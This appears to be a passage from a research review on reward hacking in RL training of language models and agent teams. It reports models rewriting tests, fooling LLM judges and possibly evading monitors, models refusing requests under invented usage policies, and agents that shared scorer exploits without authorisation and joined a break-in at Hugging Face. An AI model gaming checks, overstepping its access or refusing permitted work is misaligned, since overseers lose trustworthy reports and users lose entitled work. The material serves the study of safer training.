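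Repeated attacks exposed flaws that a single round of repair missed. When the researchers collected up to 15 attacks against the separated checker and made one validated repair, 83.3% of attacks made with access to the code still succeeded. The first two rounds of the attack-and-repair loop lowered that rate by about 19 percentage points, but the last five lowered it by only 4.

Protection also varied by type of task. On KernelBench, which asks for faster graphics-processor programs, the success rate of Opus 5's attacks without hints fell from 93.1% to zero. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, it fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. With access to the code, Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of attacks on KernelBench and 74.2% on SETA.

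These attackers were told to cheat, which makes the test harsh in one respect, but it is mild in another because an agent in training can make thousands of attempts and learn from the reward which ones the checker accepts. Zeng and colleagues didn't train a model against their repaired checkers, so the effect of the repairs on learned hacking is unknown.

### Adding format penalties

Some trainers leave the checker as it is and add penalties for suspicious-looking answers. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. They wanted their models to reason inside a marked section and then answer. Some responses stated the answer in that section without any reasoning, while others put the reasoning outside it. The combined reward was

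reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The correctness score is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when both the answer and the format are wrong. The early-answer penalty applies when the reasoning section closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

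| Model and test | Hacking without penalties | Hacking with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, questions like those in training | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen, other health questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama, questions like those in training | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama, other health questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

The penalties worked for Qwen, but they increased Llama's hacking and reduced its accuracy on unfamiliar questions. The test sets had only 200 questions each, and the reported uncertainty is large. The "hacking rate" also favours the method because it uses the same kind of phrase comparison and word count as the penalties. A lower rate shows that a model learned to avoid those patterns, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning determined its answer.

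### Penalising or discarding detected hacks

A trainer can also look for hacks during training, but the reward curve alone won't reveal them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows in small simulations that a checker can accept more and more answers while the share of truly correct ones falls. The trainer therefore needs a monitor, a second test or model that flags suspected hacks.

*Steering RL Training* compared penalizing flagged rollouts, which subtracts from their reward, with screening them, which leaves them out of the update. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution replace the function that tested it. Before this training, the model tried to do so in 0.09% of its answers. After training without any intervention, 79% of its answers were hacks, and another 14% were correct but also tried to replace the test.

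With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both resulting models wrote better code than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Screening was slightly less effective because correct answers that also replaced the test stayed in training, and rewarding them continued to reinforce replacing the test.

Imperfect monitors also flagged honest answers, and the more mistakes they made, the less the model learned about programming. Penalties suppressed hacking more reliably, but with equally accurate monitors, screening preserved 2.3 percentage points more coding skill. When the monitor was a language model that was right only about half the time during training, two of three screening runs still ended in hacking. Penalties with the same monitor gave some protection because, despite many false alarms, it caught 85–95%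 of the hacks.

The trained model may also have learned to evade the monitors. In runs where hacking took hold, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from the start to the end of training. In one run, the model produced unusually long answers, which the language-model monitor judged less accurately. There were too few runs with hacking to establish why accuracy fell, and results varied widely between runs with the same settings.

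The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the trainer asks for the hack during training and removes the request afterwards, in the hope that the model will hack only on request. This gave incomplete protection, and some models hacked almost as much as without it. A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical conversation task that partly rewarded flattery. On this task, the best interventions again performed about as well as training without a loophole.

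*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested similar methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned a hack from example solutions before reinforcement learning. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, but it could pass the test by changing the target. Penalties, inoculation prompting and removing hacked examples beforehand all brought hacking below 20%. Only penalties and removing hacked examples preserved performance on the real task. With the hacked examples removed, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

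GRPO helps explain why a penalty can work better than simply giving a detected hack no reward. Suppose a group contains two hacks that pass a weak checker and two honest failures:

| Reward for each hack | Reward for each honest failure | Advantage for each hack | Advantage for each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undetected) | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Removing the reward only stops this group from reinforcing the hack, whereas a penalty trains the model to avoid it. In a team with a shared reward, however, the penalty would also fall on a reviewer that had objected to the hack.

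Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, confirmed this advantage on the same programming loophole, using the problems' real tests as a strict check. Even when they checked every passing rollout, 1% to 21% of rollouts were still hacked late in training if detected hacks were only treated as failures. The penalty removed these hacks in all three runs.

Strict checks can take a lot of resources, so the researchers also asked which rollouts to check if a trainer can check only about a third of those that pass. Checks work best in groups where few rollouts passed, because a passing hack there gets a larger advantage. In a group of sixteen, a hack that is the only rollout to pass gets an advantage of about +3.9, while each of eight passing rollouts gets only +1. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first brought hacking close to zero within about ten updates. Checking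 random groups left 36–52% of rollouts hacked, compared with 53% without any checks.

Targeted checks still have to cover enough rollouts. Checking 20% of passing rollouts worked, but at 10%, hacking stayed above 40% in both runs. How rollouts are chosen for checking can also affect the model's real skill. In the number task from *Countdown-Code*, two other methods checked rollouts at random and gave each detected hack a larger correction to make up for those they missed. Both also suppressed hacking, but they left accuracy on new problems 6 to 12 percentage points lower than targeted checks did.

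Li and colleagues followed training for only 40 updates and assumed that the strict check was reliable. If that check had blind spots, the same penalties would push the model towards hacks that neither check could detect.

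## Do teams of agents hack rewards more than single agents?

Nobody has shown that teams in general hack rewards more than single agents. The most direct experiment trained both on the same flawed reward, and the difference in hacking was small enough to be due to chance. How the trainer divided the reward within the team had a clearer effect.

### One agent and three under the same judge

In a 2026 course project at Stanford, Park trained language models to write short Python programs, with a weaker model as judge. Each agent was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with its own small set of trainable weights. The agents took turns in a chat, for at most eight turns, until one of them submitted a program. Their instructions said the chat was private, but the judge, Llama-3.2-3B, read all of it along with the program and gave a score from 0 to 1. Park also ran each program on real tests and recorded the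 results, but did not use them in training.

The measure of hacking was the judge's average score minus the true pass rate. Park compared a single agent with teams of three, which received the judge's score in one of three ways:

- With a shared reward, every agent received the full score.
- With individual grades, the judge also graded each agent's contribution, and the agent received its own grade.
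- With counterfactual credit, each agent received the change in the judge's score when Park resampled that agent's contribution and kept the others'.

| Set-up | True pass rate | Judge's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Team, individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
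| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

These figures come from 50 problems that the agents had not trained on. Park trained each setup five times for 240 steps, using a different random seed each time. The ± values are standard errors across the five runs.

The team with a shared reward had a gap 0.09 larger than the single agent's, but this difference is smaller than its standard error of √(0.07² + 0.08²), or about 0.11. If the true difference were 0.09 and the runs varied as much as these did, Park would have needed about 28 runs of each set-up to detect it at two standard errors.

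The team with counterfactual credit had a gap 0.22 smaller than either other team's, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors from the shared-reward team and 4 from the team with individual grades. But its gap was only 1.4 standard errors below the single agent's, so it didn't clearly hack less than one agent.

The gap also depends on how often the programs pass. Across all the set-ups, the judge gave failing programs 0.61 on average and passing ones 0.73. At those averages, a team that passes 50% of the time would have a gap of 0.17 and one that passes 60% of the time a gap of 0.08, even if neither had learned to exploit the judge. The difference in pass rates therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.22 difference in gap between the shared reward and counterfactual credit.

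The rest is closer to what people mean by hacking. Based on their pass rates, the team with a shared reward should have averaged 0.67 from the judge but got 0.75, while the single agent should have averaged 0.66 but got 0.58. Perhaps the judge gives higher scores when it sees a discussion, as its praise for one failing team's "peer review" suggests. But the single agent's runs varied so much that this is only a guess.

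Nearly all of the judge's mistakes favoured the agents. The judge gave a failing program at least 0.5 on 40.5% of the tasks, and a passing program less than 0.5 on only 1.3%. One program that counted how often a phrase occurs in a text got 0.8, although it missed overlapping occurrences and so would find "aa" once in "aaa" instead of twice.

The reason counterfactual credit helped is less obvious. Park argues that it ties an agent's reward to the real effect of its work. A message earns nothing if it raises the judge's score no more than its replacement would, which should discourage empty talk. But the effect is still measured by the judge's score, so an agent would still be rewarded for a trick that reliably raised that score. Park also says that the benefit grew with training, but between steps 120 and 240 the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit and from 0.31 to 0.25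 with individual grades, so the difference between the two hardly changed.

Park looked for behaviour that only a team could show, with little success. Replacing one trained team member with an untrained copy changed the judge's score by at most 0.03. Park takes this as a sign of little free-riding, though replacing an agent that contributed little would also barely change the score. In another test, a simple classifier predicted from the chat's words whether an attempt's gap was large or small. It was right 67–74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Park calls this a test for collusion, but the classifier was most accurate on the single agent, which had no teammates to collude with.

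These results come from five seeds, one pair of models and one family of tasks. In an earlier, smaller sample of Park's, agents that believed their chat was private seemed to behave differently at step 120 from agents that knew about the monitoring, but the difference did not hold up with more seeds and longer training. The experiment also had no team that learned from the tests themselves, so we can't tell from it whether teams and single agents would differ under a checker.

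Some related evidence doesn't depend on a weak judge. Park cites Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found that organisations of AI agents reached more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did, because of how they divided and coordinated the work.

### Single-player and two-player games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, May 2026) offers a broader but looser comparison. The researchers planted exploits in text games and had a program record every use. Their benchmark, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, has 13 single-player games, such as Wordle and Sudoku, and eight two-player games, such as Battleship and haggling over a used car. Each of twelve existing models did five runs of every game, with three plays per run and a memory of the earlier plays in that run. The hack rate is the share of runs with at least one hack.

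| Planted exploit | Players | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the solution | One | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| A bug in the game's code | One | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | Two | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A file that changes what the opponent reads | Two | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The two single-player rates average about 24% and the two-player rates about 11%. This difference doesn't show that models are more honest when another player is present, because the second player is an opponent, not a teammate, and the exploits are different. A solution file gives a single player the answer, while an opponent's instructions may be of little use.

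The pattern also differs between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the single-player exploits in 7% and 8% of runs and the two-player exploits in 34% and 31%. OpenAI's o3 used the single-player exploits in 29% and 35% of runs and never used the two-player ones. None of the models was trained in these games, so the rates reflect behavior they already had. Roth and colleagues add that a model may open a file out of curiosity, without meaning to cheat.

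Two of their smaller experiments are more useful for thinking about teams. In one, they told a model that its opponent was very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. This changed most models' hack rates by less than one standard error. In the other, they made three single-player games harder in five stages, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models hacked more as the difficulty rose.

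Task difficulty could easily distort a comparison between teams and single agents. Trainers tend to give teams harder tasks, as Moonshot did when it chose problems that one agent would struggle to finish. If the teams then hacked more, task difficulty alone might explain it.

### When one agent's exploit reaches the others

Neither study let agents with separate tasks share exploits, which is where the number of agents could matter most. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of finding an exploit. If they work apart, on average one of them will find and use it. If they share everything, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds it and all 100 can use it. If all 100 then use it, the expected share of agents that hack rises from 1% to 63%, even though no agent is more inclined to look for hacks.

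In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills, and meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated without authorisation and shared ways to satisfy the test's automatic scorer. About 700 later joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

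The scoring gave the agents little reason to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. On an impossible task, honest work and giving up both score 0, so even a cheat that is unlikely to work raises the expected score, just as guessing does on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

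The agents soon worked out how to get correct answers by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI had used a version that checked only the answer, so the agents' further work, including the break-in, did not raise their score.

OpenAI now plans wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An honest agent could then earn some reward on an impossible task. If stopping earns *s* and cheating earns 1 with probability *q*, stopping has the higher expected reward whenever *s* is greater than *q*. But if the reward for stopping is too high, agents will stop on tasks they could have solved, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's model declined nearly every problem when the penalty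 for wrong answers was too large.

The incident also points to a difficulty with this plan. Because the agents expected the scorer to examine their methods, many of them tried to make cheated answers look legitimate. A grader that actually examined methods would give agents a reason to do this, and it would need records that they can't alter. Securing the environment around the grader becomes more important when it has more to check.

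None of this gives a hack rate for teams. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents but had no matching group that couldn't communicate. Agents had also been cheating alone. In an earlier training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that agents were looking for hidden files or evaluation code at a rising rate. Wijk and colleagues conclude, however, that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have alone.

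### Why some agents gave up their own score

An agent loses very little by sharing an exploit with the others. Some of the agents went further and ended their own runs early, or risked failing their own tasks, to gather information for the others. This is hard to explain as ordinary reward hacking, since an agent that gives up its score gets less reward.

Training agents on their own scores should instead push them to defect, even when they are copies of one model. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* explains why. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that Piche and colleagues used, if a model's copies cooperate half the time, a rollout that cooperates earns 1.5 points on average and one that defects earns 3. Training that compares each rollout with the group's average therefore reinforces defection.

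One proposed explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model in groups that shared a reward. Suppose five agents each have their own task and all receive the sum of the five scores. One agent has a 40% chance of solving its task, and the other four have 10% each. If the first agent gives up its task to investigate something useful to the other four, each of their chances rises to 30%. Its own expected score falls from 0.4 to 0, but the expected sum rises from 0.8 to 1.2. Training on the sum would reinforce this sacrifice, and the model might keep making it in a later test where agents don't share a score.

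Multi-agent training could have taught agents to sacrifice their own scores only if each agent had a score and the training combined them. Training an orchestrator with sub-agents that never submit a scored answer wouldn't teach this. OpenAI says that it trains agents to communicate on a shared task. In earlier training, it also found rare cases of agents without communication tools collaborating through side channels, which it believes generalised from multi-agent training. That would explain why agents sought one another out, but it doesn't establish that they learned to sacrifice their scores, because OpenAI doesn't say how it divided the rewards.

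A simpler explanation is that the agents were following instructions. A sub-agent learns to do what an orchestrator asks, and it may also obey a stranger. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it was unsure whether an action was authorised, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues found agents that recruited others for risky experiments and pressed them to keep their promises. If shared rewards caused the sacrifices, they should become more common as the expected benefit to the group grows, whereas if obedience caused them, they should depend on who asks and how insistently.

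In the transcripts, one agent dropped a risky experiment because it judged that the others would learn too little to justify endangering its own task. Another agent had plenty of its budget left and hesitated to end its run, but agreed after others urged it to.

That second agent also thought its own score was probably lost already. Many agents had seen an answer obtained by cheating and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Such an agent thinks it loses nothing by volunteering. This explains many of the sacrifices without assuming any special training, but it doesn't explain why the agents cared to help at all.

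The agents may have expected help in return, since some offered their expertise in exchange for assistance, but an agent can't receive help after it ends its run. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests looking at the agents' vocabulary instead, because what a model calls itself may affect how it acts. The agents often called themselves a swarm, a word associated with both collective intelligence and stupid or destructive behaviour. It is hard to tell from transcripts whether the word influenced their behaviour or only described it.

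Helping others was a minority motive for joining the break-in. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help or repay their peers. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol was itself responsible for about 5% of the activity under investigation.

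The facts that would decide between these explanations aren't public. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and the investigators couldn't run that model. A useful experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one rewarded for individual scores and the other for the sum of those scores, and then see whether each copy helps strangers when doing so leaves it worse off.

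## What can be done when the result cannot be checked?

Teams of agents also write market reports, give medical advice and propose research, and this work usually has no reference answer. Two good reports on the same question may hardly share a sentence, and a research proposal may take years to prove right or wrong. A trainer can have a judge give the work an overall score or grade it against a list of criteria, or can have several models debate before one of them decides. The alternative is to train the agents on checkable tasks and hope that the skills carry over.

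An overall score is the simplest option, but it depends on the judge's taste. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that off-the-shelf judges underrated expert human writing relative to fluent prose from language models, even when judging against generated criteria, so an agent trained on their scores would learn to write worse.

Most of the experiments below trained a single model.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one request. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For a question about a drug's side effects, the rubric might give 5 points for naming the most serious one, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for saying how common that side effect is. An answer that meets only the first two criteria gets a reward of 8/10 = 0.8.

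An agent can raise this reward in two ways without improving its answer. It can write something vague about frequency that the judge mistakes for an estimate. Or it can meet all three criteria and add several false claims. Even a perfect judge would give that answer full marks, because no criterion in the rubric covers the false claims.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately. The researchers used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with one judge supplying the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but took no part in training. Every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated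 the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Initial agreement with the panel | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% medical, 76% science | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% on both | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with this judge peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

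The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when the answer met only some parts of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the errors.

To look for omissions in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained model with the medical model trained by the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

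The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, the panel could have blind spots of its own, and the researchers trained each set-up only once. Still, the stronger judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. It couldn't eliminate the loss because it was applying the same incomplete rubrics.

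*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends including negative criteria for common or dangerous errors, but no one can list every way an answer might mislead. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random at each step, which makes a rubric harder to exploit but can't add a missing criterion. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) tests whether a criterion separates good work from bad. If 80% of failed attempts violate a criterion and 30% of successful ones do, its discrimination score is 0.5. The test requires some tasks for which the trainer already knows which attempts succeeded.

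A trainer can also stop early, but the training judge's score doesn't indicate when, since it was at or near its highest at the end of all four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues found a better signal by having the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measuring the probability it assigned to those answers when the rubric was removed. This measure peaked within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score in every run. It relies on the same rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits.

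### Judges that drift with the agents

A judge's score can stop reflecting the quality of answers even if the judge never changes, because the agents learn which bad answers it accepts and write more of them. The risk seems greater when the judge is a copy of an agent or learns alongside it, because the two may make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this effect on tasks with known answers that are hidden from the judge. They can also plant known biases in a judge and watch when an agent starts to exploit them, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) did in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

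In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solve school mathematics problems and judge its own solutions. Training raised the pass rate from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's written reasoning. A judge can inflate the pass rate only by passing wrong answers, so the pass rate can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the models could reason and started out 76–88% correct, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. Self-judging is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the agents usually fail.

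A Qwen agent's wrong answers also became more convincing to judges from other model families, which are often suggested as a safeguard. Llama accepted 57% of them after training, up from 48%, and Gemma accepted 92%, up from 76%. A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou used this unanimous panel as the reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

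A judge from another family can even be easier to fool. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same kind of problems with fixed judges from different families. Before training, the model solved 33% of the test problems.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 updates |
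|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 27% | 89% | 21% |

The judge from the model's own family was fooled least. It had also been the most accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, and across Wang's twelve pairs of models and judges, more accurate judges tended to be fooled less. Even so, the Qwen judge accepted a solution in which a larger Qwen model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Rewarding correct answers didn't clearly improve the small model either, but the model's accuracy ended at 32%, well above the 21% under the OLMo judge. These results suggest choosing a judge first for its accuracy on the task and second for its family.

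Zhou got better results by making the judge write its own answer before using the agent's. Qwen accepted 72% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1% when it had to commit to an answer first. The judge must be able to do the task, though. On programming problems, committing first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it doesn't yet work for a report.

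For open-ended work, researchers often test the agent with a stronger judge, but that judge can also be fooled. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose while GPT-OSS-120B's eventually fell. When the small judges reasoned first, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too.

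The models in the second result had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and claim in a note that the refusal was appropriate. The result looked like a success before the researchers read the responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

The evidence for co-trained judges is hard to interpret when it comes from another language model. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that training the evaluator and the agent together worked better than using fixed rubrics from a much larger model, by 3.4 to 13.0 points on four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 as a second judge. Updating a judge may well help it respond to new tricks, but two language models can agree because the same trick works on both, so people still need to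 read some of the answers.

### Training the critic on known verdicts

Trainers can also make the judge more reliable by training it on cases where the right verdict is known. *CriticLean* (2025) does this for translating mathematical problems into Lean. The Lean compiler can reject a badly formed statement, but it can't check whether a well-formed one means the same as the original. For example, a translation of the 360 problem that left out the word "positive" could still compile, but the answer would be 48 instead of 24.

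CriticLean therefore trains a critic to compare the two versions. The reward is 1 if the critic's verdict matches an expert's label and is in a valid format, and 0 otherwise. (Zhang's survey incorrectly describes this reward as coming from Lean's acceptance.) For a 32-billion-parameter critic, this training raised the share of wrong translations it caught from 75.2% to 85.6%, but lowered the share of correct translations it accepted from 96.0% to 88.4%.

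The researchers then tested the formal check and the critic together on 50 problems, with people judging the translations. A single attempt was right 38% of the time. Repeating attempts until one compiled raised this to 54%, and repeating them until the critic also approved raised it to 84%. The translating model wasn't trained during this test, so it couldn't learn which errors the critic missed.

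The same division of labour could help with reports. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in the cited source, and a critic trained on expert labels can judge whether the quotation supports the claim. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly splits rubrics, using programs for the criteria they can check and a judge for the rest. Agents then have fewer criteria on which they can fool the judge.

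### Rewards from debate and discussion

Only four of the 84 works in Zhang's collection use rewards from debate. These rewards may depend on ground truth or only on the models' opinions.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a single model to propose research ideas. They gave it questions from published papers but hid the papers' solutions. Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B, none of which learned during training, judged each proposal. Two acted as analysts and discussed whether it matched the paper's central method, and the third, an evaluator, gave a reward of 1 or 0. Comparing proposals with the published solution means the reward doesn't depend on the discussion alone, but a good idea that differs from that solution earns nothing.

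The model had exploited an earlier judge by writing a placeholder such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the paper's abstract, filled in the idea itself and approved the proposal. The researchers compared judges on 177 proposals labelled by experts. Of the proposals that a single judge accepted, 85% were matches according to the experts. For the debating judge, the figure was 100%, but it accepted only 30% of the proposals that experts considered a match. The researchers had used these 177 cases to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new cases may be lower.

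Rejecting so many good proposals makes the reward sparse. If 20% of the model's proposals deserve a reward and the judge accepts 30% of those, only 6% receive one. The chance that all eight rollouts in a GRPO group score 0 rises from 17% to 61%.

Experts rated the models' ideas on 30 open research questions. The trained model's ideas scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model's. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 compared with 3.29. The trained model could choose the best of ten ideas, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

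In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained teams without any outside reference. One agent proposes a solution, another criticises it, and an agent acting as scorer reads both and gives the solution 1, 2 or 3. The rewards are

solver's reward = (score − 1) / 2

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward

The scorer gains no reward by favouring either side and loses reward only for an invalid format. When the researchers removed the scorer and rewarded critics for agreeing with one another, the agents learned to approve every solution. Their reward rose towards the maximum, but they performed worse than untrained agents.

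With the scorer, the two rewards always add up to 1, so their average would be 0.5 even if every score were wrong. Xue and colleagues treat the average staying near 0.5 as a sign of stable training, but the improvement in accuracy is better evidence. When the trained agents answered alone, their scores on seven benchmarks rose by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 1.1 for agents trained in debates with a checker. The models could probably already recognise many good criticisms, which would have kept the scores informative. But all seven benchmarks have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for reports or advice.

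### Checkable practice or an imperfect judge

Training on checkable tasks avoids these judges, but it may not teach what the real task requires. CoSIR's agents learned to share information in a simple game and still did so in other collaboration tasks, though the gains were only a few points.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with a checker and training with a reward model, using single models that answered in one turn. Training with a checker improved open-ended answers only up to a point, regardless of the training prompts. Further gains required a reward model and were larger when the training prompts were more open-ended. Training on chat with a reward model also improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker.

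This favours training on the real task, but models also judged the open-ended answers. The gains held across several judges, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain them. A shared preference for longer or more confident answers could still account for some of the gains. The study also didn't cover long agent tasks, where a judge sees more material and has more chances to make mistakes.

How much a trainer relies on a judge should depend on how easily people would notice a bad result. An editor can usually see that a report is padded, so a trainer can use a judge and stop training when human readers no longer prefer the newer versions. A false claim in medical advice is harder to spot, so it seems safer to train the agents mainly on checkable parts of the work, such as finding the right source or calculating a dose, and to use the judge only briefly for clarity and tone.
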